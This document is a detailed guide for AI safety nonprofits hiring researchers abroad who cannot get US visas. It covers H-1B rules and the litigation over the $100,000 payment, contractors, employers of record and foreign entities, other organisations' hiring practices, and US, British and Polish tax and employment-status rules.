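# Hiring AI safety researchers who cannot get a visa: contractors, employers of record and overseas offices

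## Why a hire cannot come, and the ways to employ them abroad

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems reliable and controllable, and test whether they are. Much of this work takes place at small nonprofits and at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Many of these organisations have their hub, the city where their main team works in person, in Berkeley, San Francisco or London. Many people who can do the research live in other countries and have no right to work in the United States or Britain. An employer that wants to hire one of them can try to get a visa, or pay the person to work somewhere else. The legal arrangements for employing someone abroad differ in who counts as the employer, who handles the tax and who owns the research.

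Suppose a nonprofit in Berkeley offers a job in May 2026 to a researcher in Bangalore, an Indian citizen who has never worked in the United States. Both sides want the job to start in September.

### The visa

The usual visa for such a job is the H-1B, which lets a US employer hire a foreign graduate for specialised work for up to six years. The employer has to petition for it. Congress limits approvals to 65,000 a year for most private employers, plus another 20,000 for holders of advanced degrees (federal judge Leo Sorokin, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Only people with an advanced degree from an American institution qualify for the extra 20,000 (Department of Homeland Security, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, 2026).

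Demand usually exceeds the cap, and when it does, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides petitions, holds a lottery. Employers first register candidates online during a short window, normally in March. Selected employers then have at least 90 days to file the petition, and work can begin on 1 October, the start of the fiscal year. An offer made in May 2026 misses that year's window, so the nonprofit would register in March 2027 and, if selected, could have the researcher in Berkeley in October 2027, seventeen months after the offer.

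Salary now affects the odds of selection in the H-1B lottery. Since February 2026, USCIS has entered each registration one to four times, depending on which of four official wage levels the offered salary reaches for that occupation and area. The National Law Review's *H-1B Program Update* (2026) reports that the government projects a chance of about 15% at the lowest level, 31% at the second, 46% at the third and 61% at the top, compared with roughly 30% for everyone under the old random draw. If those odds held from year to year, a researcher on a second-level salary would have an almost even chance of losing two draws in a row. A nonprofit that pays less than a lab for the same job may have its offer placed a level lower, which would give its candidate worse odds than the lab's.

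The cap does not apply to universities, nonprofits affiliated with them, or nonprofit and governmental research organisations. These cap-exempt employers skip the lottery registration and can file at any time of year. If the Berkeley nonprofit qualifies as a research organisation, it can make an offer in May and petition the same month. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, hires this way, but a frontier lab that operates as an ordinary company cannot. USCIS counts each person against the cap only once, so someone who has already come through the lottery can usually change jobs without entering it again. A researcher who arrived through a cap-exempt employer has never been counted, so they will normally need a place under the cap if they later want to move from the nonprofit to a lab.

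Even after a petition is approved, a researcher who lives abroad generally still needs a visa from a US consulate, and the officer there can refuse it or delay the case. Sorokin quotes the Supreme Court's rule that federal courts cannot review an officer's denial of a visa, though they can hear challenges to the policies behind such decisions. Stricter vetting and slower processing had affected companies' hiring plans by September 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). A small nonprofit can do little about this stage except start early.

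A candidate's nationality may qualify them for another work visa. Australians can use the E-3, citizens of Chile and Singapore can use the H-1B1, and Canadians and Mexicans in certain professions can use the TN. The Indian researcher qualifies for none of these. The main remaining options are the O-1, for people with a record of extraordinary achievement, and an exchange visa, which has its own conditions.

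### The $100,000 payment

On 19 September 2025, President Trump ordered officials to restrict decisions on H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States unless a payment of $100,000 accompanied them (White House, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, 2025). The order took effect two days later and was to last twelve months. Government fees for a petition had previously been between $960 and $7,595, according to the figures in Sorokin's judgment. The employer had to pay the $100,000 once, before filing, and so before it knew whether USCIS would approve the petition.

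USCIS narrowed the scope of the payment on 20 October 2025. Its guidance applied the payment to new petitions for people outside the country without a valid H-1B visa, and to some petitions for people inside it, such as those USCIS found ineligible to change status without leaving. The payment would usually not apply to a foreign student at Berkeley who moved from a student visa to an H-1B, but it would apply to the researcher in Bangalore.

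Lawyers gave contradictory advice on whether cap-exempt employers had to pay. The National Law Review article lists cap-exempt petitions among those outside the proclamation, but UT Southwestern's *FAQ*, written for staff at a cap-exempt medical university in Texas, says the proclamation does not distinguish between cap-exempt and cap-subject employers. Foster Global's *USCIS Provides Updated Guidance Regarding $100,000 Payment Requirement for Certain H-1B Petitions* likewise concluded that cap-exempt institutions appeared to owe the money unless they won an individual exception.

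The primary documents support UT Southwestern and Foster Global. The proclamation applies to H-1B petitions for workers abroad and allows exceptions only where the Secretary of Homeland Security finds them in the national interest. Sorokin describes the payment as an addition to "all H-1B petitions" and found no evidence that the agencies had considered exempting cap-exempt employers. The states that sued complained partly about hiring at their public universities, which are cap-exempt. So in the winter of 2025–26, a cap-exempt safety nonprofit could avoid the lottery and still owe $100,000 for a hire from Bangalore.

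The courts then disagreed about whether the president could demand the money. On 23 December 2025, a district court in Washington, DC upheld the payment against a challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities. The judge relied on a statute that lets the president restrict the entry of foreigners when he finds it detrimental to the country, and required only a rational connection between the payment and a legitimate purpose. Sorokin, ruling in Massachusetts on 8 June 2026 for twenty states, accepted that the payment works as a restriction on entry. But he held that it is also a tax, and that Congress never gave the president its power to tax. He also found that the agencies had skipped the public consultation that US law requires for new rules. He vacated the policy, which lifted the payment for every employer in the country, not just the states that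 had sued.

The government appealed, and almost at once Sorokin briefly stayed his own order, on condition that the government ask the appeals court for a longer stay by 18 June. In the meantime, USCIS could require the payment again, as the law firm Fragomen told employers. The First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, refused the longer stay on 24 July (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Four days later USCIS agreed to stop collecting the payment, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *CA1 Denies Government's Request for Stay* (2026).

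Trump nevertheless extended the proclamation for another year on 18 September 2026. Twelve days later, a second federal judge blocked the payment in a suit led by Global Nurse Force. *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked* (Ramesh, 2026) attributes that decision to the way the government made the rule. The payment was still suspended on 23 November 2026 while the litigation continued, according to that day's update of *Visa and immigration policy* by the American Institute of Physics (AIP). AIP reads the second judge's order as leaving both proclamations formally in place but preventing the government from enforcing either.

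While the Massachusetts order stands, a cap-exempt nonprofit that petitions for someone abroad in December 2026 pays only the ordinary fees. This may not last. The First Circuit has refused a stay, but that is not a final ruling, and the Chamber of Commerce's appeal could produce a conflicting decision and take the question to the Supreme Court. The Department of Homeland Security has also written that it would collect the $100,000 payment if the order were lifted. It did not make clear whether it would pursue employers that had filed in the meantime, so a cautious nonprofit might want to plan how it would pay.

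Labs could also face a new fee of $103,265 per petition, which the Department of Homeland Security proposed in August 2026. It would apply to every petition under the cap, including those for people already in the United States, but not to cap-exempt petitions. The department calculated the fee by dividing about $8.8 billion of immigration costs, spread over several departments, by 85,000 petitions. If the proposal became law and the courts also revived the proclamation's payment, a lab hiring from abroad would owe both, $203,265 in all. The department argues that employers can afford the new fee because the median H-1B worker earned $133,000 in fiscal year 2025 and may stay for six years. AIP expects legal challenges because the statute ties such fees to the cost of handling immigration cases, and the department interprets that cost far more broadly than before.

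### Four ways to employ someone abroad

None of this prevents the researcher from working for the nonprofit. It prevents them from doing so in Berkeley, at least by September.

The simplest arrangement is to engage the researcher as a contractor, a self-employed person who sells services under a contract. The nonprofit and the researcher agree on a piece of work and a price, and the researcher sends invoices. This suits a defined project better than a permanent place on the team. If the nonprofit sets the researcher's hours and supervises the work day by day, an Indian court or tax office may decide that the researcher is legally an employee and that treating them as a contractor was misclassification.

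An employer of record (EOR) is a company that legally employs a worker in the worker's own country while another organisation directs the work and pays the cost plus a fee. The researcher would sign an employment contract with an EOR in India and join its payroll, but would take instructions from the nonprofit in Berkeley. The nonprofit, as the client, gets an employee in practice without registering in India, but it depends on the EOR's contracts to obtain the research.

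The nonprofit could also employ people in India through a foreign entity, by registering a branch, a subsidiary or a sister nonprofit there. A branch is legally part of the nonprofit, while a subsidiary or sister nonprofit is a separate legal person, and a sister nonprofit may have a board that the Berkeley organisation does not control. Setting up a foreign entity is a lot of work for one researcher, but it makes more sense if the nonprofit is likely to hire several people in the same country. In some cases, a related company abroad can also later transfer staff to the United States on an L-1 visa.

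An overseas office is a workplace in another country where several of the organisation's staff work together, usually with managers on site. It normally needs a foreign entity, so the legal position is much the same as with an entity alone, but an entity can exist for a single person working from home. Some large technology companies have expanded abroad as US visas became harder to get, but this doesn't show that the labs opened their offices for that reason.

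| Arrangement | Legal employer | Who directs the work | Who withholds tax | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Nobody: the researcher is self-employed | The client sets the task; the researcher decides how to do it | Usually nobody; the researcher pays their own tax | Usually the researcher, until a contract assigns the rights |
| Employer of record | The EOR | The client organisation | The EOR | Usually the EOR first, then the client organisation by contract |
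| Foreign entity | The entity; for a branch, the organisation itself | The entity's managers, often together with the hub | The entity | Usually the entity, which can pass the rights to the hub by agreement |
| Overseas office | Normally the foreign entity behind the office | Managers in the office, together with the hub | The foreign entity | As for a foreign entity |

The last column needs the most care because ownership depends on local law and on what is produced. Code, patentable inventions and datasets may each follow different rules in the same country. An organisation that cares about ownership should settle it in writing before the work starts, whichever arrangement it picks.

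### Working at home or moving to a third country

So far the researcher has stayed in Bangalore. An Indian citizen needs no visa to work in India, and a US work visa is only for work done in the United States, so nobody has to apply for one. The nonprofit's remaining problems are employment law, tax and contracts. It can use any of the four arrangements, and can start with one while it pursues a US visa.

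If the nonprofit instead suggests that the researcher move to London, the researcher needs a British visa, and far fewer arrangements will work. The main British work visa requires an employer licensed to sponsor foreign workers, and a contractor's client cannot normally be the sponsor. An EOR may be able to sponsor in some countries but not in others, so the nonprofit has to ask about the particular country before it signs anything. A foreign entity or an established office is the more natural sponsor, if it has the licence. There are exceptions, such as Britain's Global Talent visa, which does not require a job offer and lets its holder work as a contractor or an employee.

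A candidate who already lives in a country may not have the right to take a new job there. For example, a Chinese citizen finishing a doctorate in Zurich has a Swiss residence permit and would not need to move, but the permit may restrict them to their university, limit their hours or rule out self-employment. For hiring purposes, this candidate is closer to the researcher moving to London than to the one staying in Bangalore. The nonprofit should ask what the permit allows and when it expires before offering a contractor agreement or a job through an EOR.

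## How safety nonprofits choose an arrangement

An employer can settle most of the choice by answering five questions in order, because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. Can the person get a visa for the hub, and how soon?
2. Where may they lawfully work now?
3. How long will the work last, and will it take up all of their time?
4. Does the work need the office, or restricted material?
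5. How many people will the organisation hire in that country?

Few safety organisations publicly explain how they choose an arrangement. But nearly all of them publish job adverts, which often show where they will hire, which visas they will sponsor and who the legal employer will be.

### Can the person get a visa, and how soon?

A cap-exempt nonprofit that wants someone in Berkeley for a technical job should normally petition for an H-1B straight away and treat any other arrangement as temporary. In March 2026 job postings, METR (2026) told researchers and engineers without US work authorisation that it could likely sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B. On an enquiry form dating from January 2023, however, METR saw only a small chance of sponsoring non-technical staff and expected to try only for exceptional candidates. The H-1B is for specialised work, so an office manager will usually be harder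 to sponsor than a machine learning engineer.

METR says on the same form that it avoids the lottery because it is a nonprofit. But not every nonprofit is cap-exempt, so one that mainly campaigns or makes grants should get legal advice before promising anyone a visa.

Even an organisation with its own immigration staff may not sponsor a visa for every job. In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, wanted to hire someone whose duties would include leading its US immigration strategy. According to Coefficient Giving's *Global Employment Lead*, it could not sponsor a visa for that job but would hire someone abroad who kept US business hours.

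Visas can also cause problems before a candidate has an offer. METR's hiring process often includes an in-person trial of about two days, and METR warns on its *Careers* page that visa restrictions can affect whether it pays for the trial. A candidate abroad should ask early what a visitor visa allows them to do and whether they can accept money for it.

The purpose of an arrangement abroad depends on how long the visa will take. If the researcher will probably reach Berkeley within a few months, the nonprofit needs something it can start quickly and end cleanly. That usually means an EOR, or a contract if there is a separate piece of work for the researcher in the meantime. A lab subject to the cap may need to bridge seventeen months or more, which is a long time to treat a full-time colleague as a contractor. If nobody expects a visa, or the researcher doesn't want to move, the job abroad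 is permanent, and the employer has to consider pensions, leave and promotion as it would for anyone else.

### Where may they work now?

Rethink Priorities, a US think tank with remote staff in 15 countries, will consider applicants in most places if they have local work authorisation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, can also hire in many countries and has invited applicants to check whether theirs is one of them before applying. If an applicant already has an unrestricted right to work where they live, the employer can consider the nature of the work next.

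A researcher without the right to work in a country needs a sponsor, and some safety groups can sponsor people in a second country. Timaeus, a group of about 20 people who study how neural networks learn, has offices in Berkeley, London and Melbourne. In April 2026, it offered visa sponsorship for London, but for Berkeley only in certain cases. For a researcher who cannot get into the United States, a job in London may be better than working alone in their home country, if they want to live there.

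The employer's legal structure can also rule out some arrangements. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) operates under a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that handles money and employment for smaller projects. CARMA explains in *Senior Technical Specialist, AI Risk Assessment* that its sponsor can employ only people authorised to work in the United States. CARMA would engage anyone else as a contractor on project-focused work, and it does not sponsor visas. A sponsored project that wants a permanent, full-time colleague in Bangalore should ask whether its sponsor could sign with an EOR. If it cannot, the job has to be reshaped into project work that a contractor could plausibly do.

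### How long will the work last?

Short, self-contained work suits a contractor. In 2025 FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit in Berkeley, wanted someone to rebuild its events databases over about three months. Its job posting, *Technical Ops Specialist (Tools & Systems)*, offered an independent contract at $50 to $80 an hour. FAR.AI required availability in US time zones and strongly preferred forty hours a week. Such demands can make a contractor look like an employee, although the short term and definite end product make that less likely.

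Research contracts are harder to classify, and grants often determine their length. In January 2026 the contractor roles in Timaeus' *Research Scientist* depended on particular grants of six months to a year. Timaeus hoped to move successful contractors into longer posts but would not promise this before it had the money. It paid $50 to $100 an hour, which it calculated by adding about 30% to a salary band of $80,000 to $160,000. An increase of exactly 30% gives these rates for a year of 2,080 hours. A researcher who would earn $100,000 as an employee would therefore invoice about $130,000 and have to cover their own insurance, pension and holidays from the difference.

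By April, Timaeus was offering employment or a contract, depending on the candidate's preference and location. In most countries, however, legal status depends on how the person actually works, so preference alone doesn't settle it. An employer with a one-year grant can offer a fixed-term job instead of using a contractor. FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it engages both employees and contractors on fixed-term and permanent terms.

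The choice depends on whether the researcher works only for the nonprofit, as well as on how long the work lasts. Timaeus is starting a fellowship for senior academics who want to contribute to its research while keeping their posts. A professor who contributes one day a week, on their own schedule, can fairly easily work as a contractor if the university agrees. A researcher who works full time for one organisation, with no end date and a manager who sets priorities each week, needs an employer, either an EOR or a foreign entity.

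### Does it need the office, or restricted material?

Some safety work takes place inside the labs. In August 2026 METR was looking for investigators to spend up to several weeks at a time in a frontier lab, usually with a few colleagues, studying incidents and attacking the systems that monitor AI agents. The job, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, pays at least $402,048 a year. An employer of record in Warsaw could pay the investigator but could not get them permission to work in a San Francisco lab, and a visitor visa does not normally cover weeks of hands-on work.

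METR was nonetheless willing to be flexible about its own office for this post, though it would ideally have the investigator in Berkeley. In another advert from the same summer, it strongly preferred in-person work. The difference may be because few people can do this work, or because being in METR's office matters less when the sensitive work happens at the lab.

Researchers with access to unreleased models do not always have to work from a particular office. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, works with labs before they release their models and wants its evaluators in London or San Francisco. FAR.AI also tests models for developers before release, but its *Research Engineer* (2026) allows remote work from most countries. Each lab's terms probably affect where researchers can work more than the type of research does.

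A nonprofit should read its agreements with labs before it offers work covered by them to someone abroad. FAR.AI sometimes signs confidentiality agreements and transfers the rights in its consulting work to the client. If an employer of record (EOR) employs the person who does that work, the rights may first have to pass from the EOR to FAR.AI, and FAR.AI has to make sure that the confidentiality terms bind someone it does not legally employ. If a lab allows access only to the nonprofit's own employees, the nonprofit cannot give the work to a contractor or to someone employed through an EOR. If access depends on being in a particular office, the nonprofit can give the researcher other work until they get a visa, such as experiments on models that anyone can download.

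### How many people will it hire there?

A foreign entity is seldom worth the trouble for one person. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving had more than 120 US employees and more than 40 people abroad. It used an EOR, but expected to move to direct employment in Britain through a new British entity. A 2025 job posting under its former name, Open Philanthropy's *Business Immigration Associate*, listed experience with UK staff as a plus because of the number of people there. The funder has not published how many of its staff live in Britain, so its case gives no exact threshold for opening an entity, but it shows that an organisation can rely on an EOR until it has dozens of people abroad.

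Whether to open a local entity depends on how many researchers a nonprofit has in that country. Four researchers in Bangalore and three in Delhi could work for one Indian entity, while seven researchers in seven European countries would need seven entities, or one employer of record that operates in all seven countries.

An organisation that already has an entity in the right country can usually employ the person directly. Sourcegraph, a software company, has a written policy, *How we engage talent outside of the US*, of using its own subsidiary where it has one. Elsewhere, it considers an employer of record in exceptional cases, after checking that its provider covers the country. A small nonprofit could adopt the same rule in a paragraph and avoid debating each hire from scratch.

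### How FAR.AI's arrangements changed

FAR.AI relied on contractors at first. In 2022, when it was called the Fund for Alignment Research, it told an applicant that it did not yet sponsor visas but could pay contractors outside the United States. It also wanted to hire a full-time operations manager, ideally in its Berkeley office, as a contractor at $30 to $70 an hour. Its early reliance on contractors therefore probably had as much to do with being a new organisation as with immigration.

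By early 2026 FAR.AI had more than 30 staff. It sponsored visas for people who would work in its office and employed people outside the United States through an employer of record. In February it told applicants, in an earlier version of *Research Engineer*, to expect a Singapore office in the third quarter as an alternative to Berkeley.

The Singapore entity came before the office. According to FAR.AI's *Technical Project Manager*, the organization was already offering in May to employ people in Singapore directly, through a company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders that suits nonprofits. FAR.AI could sponsor visas for Singapore or the United States. It kept its older arrangements for people anywhere else, who would work through an EOR or as contractors. It also planned to expand its red team, the group that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, from two people to more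 than fifteen that year.

FAR.AI announced its Singapore office on 30 July. In *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026), FAR.AI's chief growth officer, Edward Yee, points to the country's technical ambition, its commitment to responsible AI, and FAR.AI's existing relationships with two government agencies and the National University of Singapore. Yee does not mention US visas. The office gives FAR.AI somewhere to place a researcher who cannot come to Berkeley, but that may not have been a reason for opening it.

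FAR.AI's later *Research Engineer* advert, published when it had more than 50 staff, keeps the same division between direct employment, EOR and contracting. The health insurance, retirement contributions and 25 days of leave it lists are only for full-time employees in the United States, so someone in Warsaw or Singapore should ask what they would get instead. Coefficient Giving usually pays international staff the cash value of benefits that it cannot provide in their country.

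### How other organisations hire

METR and Apollo Research mostly bring people to an office. In 2025 Apollo hired only for London, sponsored British visas and considered partly remote work only in rare situations, according to Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*. The jobs site Welcome to the Jungle lists three to five days a week in its office. By June 2026 Apollo was also hiring in San Francisco and sponsoring US visas, though its *Research Scientist/Engineer* advert does not guarantee sponsorship for every candidate. The same advert offers equity, which a nonprofit cannot normally give. If Apollo now hires as an ordinary company, its H-1B petitions fall under the cap, and London may remain quicker for many of its foreign recruits.

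The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, is largely virtual. It has more than 35 people and offices in California, Washington, Brussels and London, according to FLI's *Operations Team Member*. An affiliate, the Future of Life Foundation, was recruiting for an operations job in 2025. FLI would employ a US hire, and Deel, an EOR provider, would employ anyone else, according to the foundation's *Nonprofit Operations Manager & 501(c)(4) Specialist*. The foundation made no exception for Britain or Belgium, even though FLI has offices in both countries.

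In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) advertised an operations job, *Team Member, Operations*, that was open to applicants anywhere whose working hours overlapped with US Pacific time by at least two hours. FLI said it might be able to sponsor a visa. Rethink Priorities told applicants for a research job in 2026 that it may sponsor US or British visas in certain cases.

Epoch AI is fully remote but considers time zones when hiring. In March 2026 it could hire in many countries between Pacific and Central European time, according to its *Researcher / Senior Researcher*. By July it welcomed applicants from all time zones but preferred overlap with the United States and Britain. Its *Researcher, Benchmark Reviews* also offers everyone at least 20 days a year in the Berkeley office and three staff retreats. Someone who struggles to get a visitor visa would find these benefits harder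 to use.

| Organisation | Date of advert | Place of work | Arrangement for people abroad | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, *Research Engineer* | Second half of 2026 | Berkeley, Singapore or remote | Direct employment in Singapore; EOR or contractor elsewhere | No overlap specified |
| METR | August 2026 | Berkeley preferred, with some flexibility | Cap-exempt H-1B likely for in-person work | Technical staff in the office three to five days a week |
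| Apollo Research | June 2026 | London or San Francisco | British or US visa | Flexible |
| Epoch AI | July 2026 | Remote | Hires in many countries; legal employer not specified | US and UK overlap preferred |
| Future of Life Foundation | 2025 | Remote | EOR (Deel) | Four hours' overlap with US Central time preferred |
| Timaeus | April 2026 | Remote, Berkeley, London or Melbourne | Employment or contractor | Flexible |
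| CARMA | 2026 | Remote | Contractor | No overlap specified |

For the researcher in Bangalore, working hours may be a bigger obstacle than the legal arrangement. In winter, nine in the morning in Berkeley is half past ten at night in Bangalore. The researcher could work FLI's two hours late in the evening or very early in the morning, but doing so every day for years would be hard. Bangalore is also outside both the range Epoch gave in March and the American, European and African time zones Rethink Priorities prefers.

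### What the adverts leave out

None of these organisations publishes how many people it hires under each arrangement, and US tax returns don't show it either. Nonprofits report their foreign activities on Schedule F, where they give a single figure for the employees, agents and independent contractors in each region, so a reader cannot tell how many are contractors. People hired through an EOR are even harder to identify, because the nonprofit is not their legal employer.

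The adverts also don't show why someone works abroad. Epoch's staff in Europe may have failed to get US visas, never applied for them, or preferred to live near their families. METR's March 2026 salaries started at $285,548, while Epoch's July advert went up to $200,000, so someone who takes a remote job instead of one in Berkeley may be giving up a lot of money, whether by choice or because they have no alternative. A count of remote staff would therefore overstate the effect of visas, but it would also miss people who never applied for a job because they assumed they couldn't get a visa.

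Job sites sometimes misreport visa sponsorship. One marked a 2024 policy research job at Rethink Priorities as having none, although the organisation's own advert, *Researcher / Senior Researcher*, offers it in certain cases. An applicant who needs a visa should read the full advert and then write to the organisation.

### A three-month project in Nigeria

Suppose a Berkeley nonprofit wants an engineer in Lagos, a Nigerian citizen, to build a tool that sorts the results of its model tests. The work is expected to take three months. The nonprofit should hire the engineer as a contractor. A visa would be pointless, since the project could be over before the engineer finished the petition and consular process. The engineer may lawfully work in Nigeria, and the job has a defined product and an end date. If the engineer can build the tool with public models and test data, they won't need access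 to the office or to restricted material.

At the rates for FAR.AI's database project, $50 to $80 an hour, three months of full-time work would cost roughly $26,000 to $42,000. The Lagos contract should be looser about hours, though, because a normal Berkeley workday starts at 5 p.m. in Lagos in summer and 6 p.m. in winter. The nonprofit could agree on a weekly call and a delivery date and let the engineer set the rest of the schedule, which is more pleasant for the engineer and fits contractor status better.

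If the nonprofit extends the contract twice, adds the engineer to its team meetings and begins to assign new tasks every week, the work has become a permanent job. The nonprofit should then offer the engineer employment through an employer of record (EOR) before the next extension.

### A permanent researcher in Poland

An EOR is the right choice for a Polish researcher in Warsaw who accepts a full-time research job with no end date, because the work is permanent and exclusive and one employee does not justify a Polish entity. If the researcher wants to live in Berkeley and the nonprofit is cap-exempt, the nonprofit should start the H-1B petition and employ them through the EOR until they can move. If they want to stay in Warsaw, the nonprofit doesn't need to get them a visa.

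The hours are manageable from Warsaw. It is usually nine hours ahead of Berkeley, so two hours of overlap means working until about eight in the evening, unless the Berkeley staff agree to start early. The Future of Life Foundation's four hours of overlap with US Central time would also end at about eight. Warsaw is on Central European time, at the edge of the time zone range that Epoch gave in March 2026.

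A Polish employment contract through an EOR will not work if the researcher has to sit with a team that handles unreleased models. They would need a job in Berkeley or at an office such as Apollo's in London. London would mean a visa too, because Polish citizens have needed permission to work in Britain since it left the European Union, unless they already had the right to live there.

### Four researchers in one city

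Suppose the Berkeley nonprofit wants to hire four Indian citizens in Bangalore as full-time researchers. If they were doing separate short projects, they could all be contractors, and the number would hardly matter. Since they are joining permanently, the nonprofit has to choose between an EOR and an Indian entity, depending on how long they will stay.

If two of the four researchers expect to move to Berkeley on cap-exempt visas within a year, the nonprofit should use an EOR for all four, because it will soon have only two people in India. If they want to stay, and the nonprofit plans to hire several more people around them, it is worth finding out what an entity there would cost. Even then, an EOR is a sensible way to start. FAR.AI was telling applicants about its Singapore office in February 2026 and announced it at the end of July, and four researchers who have resigned from other jobs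 cannot wait that long for a salary.

Four people in one city can also work together during their own daytime hours. The nonprofit could rent them a room, put one of them in charge and rely much less on late calls with Berkeley. It should get Indian tax advice first, particularly if the person in charge will negotiate or sign contracts on its behalf.

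## Hiring a researcher abroad as a contractor

A contract with one person abroad is quick to arrange because neither side has to register a company and the researcher doesn't have to join a payroll. The nonprofit needs a description of the work, a signed agreement, a US tax form and a way to send money. Most of the risk comes later, if the contractor starts to work like an employee.

### From the scope of work to the first payment

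The client should first write down what the contractor will deliver, by when, and how it will judge the result. The description should be specific enough that both sides can check whether the work meets it, such as "a documented tool that sorts our test results into these eight categories, by 31 March" rather than "help with our evaluations".

Next, the client should check whether the person would count as self-employed where they live. For work in Britain, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, has a free online tool for checking this. According to HMRC's *Employment status factsheet (ES/FS2)* (2022), the tool gives HMRC's view of a particular engagement if the client answers its questions accurately, and the client should keep the result with the contract.

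The contract should cover the price, delivery and payment dates, faulty work, confidentiality, ownership of the work, and how either side can end the agreement. It should also name the law that governs it. That choice helps with a dispute over an invoice, but it usually can't remove the employment protections of the country where the person works.

Each invoice should give the dates of the work and the country where the contractor did it, because the location matters for US tax. The two sides also need to agree on a currency and who pays the transfer fees. The contractor may have to register as self-employed under local law.

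### US tax on work done abroad

A US nonprofit normally withholds no US tax from a foreign contractor who works entirely abroad. The United States generally taxes nonresident foreigners only on income from US sources, according to *Nonresident aliens* from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under the IRS's *Source of income*, the source of income from services is the place where the person works, regardless of where the parties signed the contract, where the money arrives or where the payer is based. If a Berkeley nonprofit pays an engineer for three months of work in Lagos, the whole fee is therefore foreign-source income. Under Washington State University's payroll guidance, *Source of Income for Federal Taxation and Reporting Purposes*, such payments to nonresidents are neither taxable nor reportable in the United States.

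Payments for the use of a copyright follow a different rule, because their source is where the buyer uses the property. If the nonprofit also licenses code that the engineer wrote years ago and runs it in Berkeley, the licence fee may be US-source income even though the engineer never left Lagos. Pricing the licence and the new work separately is safer.

The contractor should still give the nonprofit Form W-8BEN before the first payment. On it, the contractor certifies that they are not a US person for tax purposes and that the income is theirs. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form W-8BEN* (2021), the form goes to the payer, not the IRS. It is strictly required only for income subject to withholding, and pay for work done abroad is not. The nonprofit should still collect it as a record of the contractor's foreign status. The invoices need to state where the contractor did the work, because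 the form does not.

A Form W-8BEN signed in December 2026 normally lasts until 31 December 2029. A contractor who moves to the United States before then must tell the payer within 30 days. An American citizen living in Warsaw uses Form W-9 instead. A contractor who works through their own company usually needs Form W-8BEN-E.

### Working during a visit to the United States

The tax position changes if the contractor works in the United States, even for a week. For example, say a developer in Leeds is paid a fixed $33,800 for 65 working days and works ten of them in Berkeley, on a visa that allows it. The IRS normally divides such pay by days, so ten sixty-fifths of the fee, or $5,200, is US income. Under the IRS's *Publication 515*, the nonprofit has to withhold 30% of that, $1,560, unless an exemption applies. If it doesn't, it is liable for the tax itself. It doesn't have to withhold tax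 from reimbursements for flights and hotels made under an accountable plan, which broadly means against receipts.

A tax treaty may exempt the $5,200, but the developer must claim the exemption on Form 8233, not a W-8BEN. They need a separate form for each tax year and a US taxpayer number, or proof that they have applied for one, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 8233* (2025). The nonprofit reviews and signs the form and has five days to forward it to the IRS.

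Some contractors can't claim the exemption before they are paid. Under certain treaties, including India's, a contractor who stays in the United States beyond a limit, generally 90 or 183 days, may owe US tax, and it may be unclear at the time of payment whether they will exceed that limit. In that case, the nonprofit withholds the 30% and the contractor files a US return to get it back. Residents of Hungary have had no treaty since 2024, and the United States has suspended most of its treaty with Russia.

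The IRS also exempts contractors who visit for up to 90 days and earn no more than $3,000 in total for the work, but only if the client is foreign or the work is for an American client's office abroad. A contractor who comes to Berkeley to work for a Berkeley nonprofit doesn't qualify.

### How countries decide who is an employee

The law of the country where the person works usually decides whether they are an employee, whatever the contract calls them. The lawyer Erika Collins, quoted by SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, says the main US federal laws on wages, family leave, unions and workplace safety do not apply abroad, and neither do state laws. A Berkeley nonprofit with a contractor in Warsaw therefore has to worry mainly about Polish law. The American and British tests are still useful because they list facts that matter in many countries.

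For US tax purposes, whether someone is a contractor or an employee depends mainly on whether the client has the right to control how they work. The IRS's *Publication 15-A* counts this right even if the client never uses it, which makes sense for specialists whose clients may not know enough to instruct them. The IRS also looks at who bears the costs and risks, and at the relationship as a whole, including benefits, how long the work is likely to last, and whether it is a key part of the client's regular business. Safety research is usually a key part of a safety research nonprofit's regular business, which favors classifying the researcher as an employee.

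Britain's HMRC considers someone likely to be self-employed if they can hire others to do the work, decide where, when and how to do it, make a loss, or charge a fixed price however long the job takes. HMRC's guidance for the security trade (2026) says a right to send a substitute doesn't count if the client can veto the replacement. Few nonprofits would accept an unknown substitute on a research project. *False self-employment*, from the British tax charity LITRG, adds that someone is more likely to be an employee if the client has to provide or pay for work and the person has to do it.

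Under Article 22 of Poland's Labour Code, a person is an employee if they do a particular kind of work for pay, under an employer's direction and at a place and time the employer sets. This applies even if the parties sign a civil contract instead of an employment contract.

| Test | United States | Britain | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over hours and methods | A right to direct how the person works points to employment | So does a right to control what, where, when or how they work; the client need not have all four | Direction by the employer, at a place and time it sets, is central to the definition |
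| Other clients | Contractors are generally free to look for other work | Regular work for several clients points to self-employment | Not part of the definition |
| Integration into the team | Benefits, open-ended work and work central to the client's business point to employment | Moving between tasks at the client's request, or managing its staff, points to employment | Matters mainly as evidence of direction |
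| Financial risk | A chance of profit or loss points to self-employment | So does a fixed price or a risk of loss | For income tax, someone who bears the economic risk can still count as a business |
| Right to send a substitute | Requiring a particular person to do the work is a sign of control | Helps only if the client cannot veto the substitute | Employees have to do the work themselves |

No single factor in the table determines whether someone is an employee or a contractor in any of the three countries. The IRS gives the example of an experienced tile setter who owns his tools and earns a set amount for each piece of work. He is still an employee because he works full time, follows the company's order of work and specifications, and doesn't look for other customers. A machine learning engineer with their own laptop could easily be in the same position.

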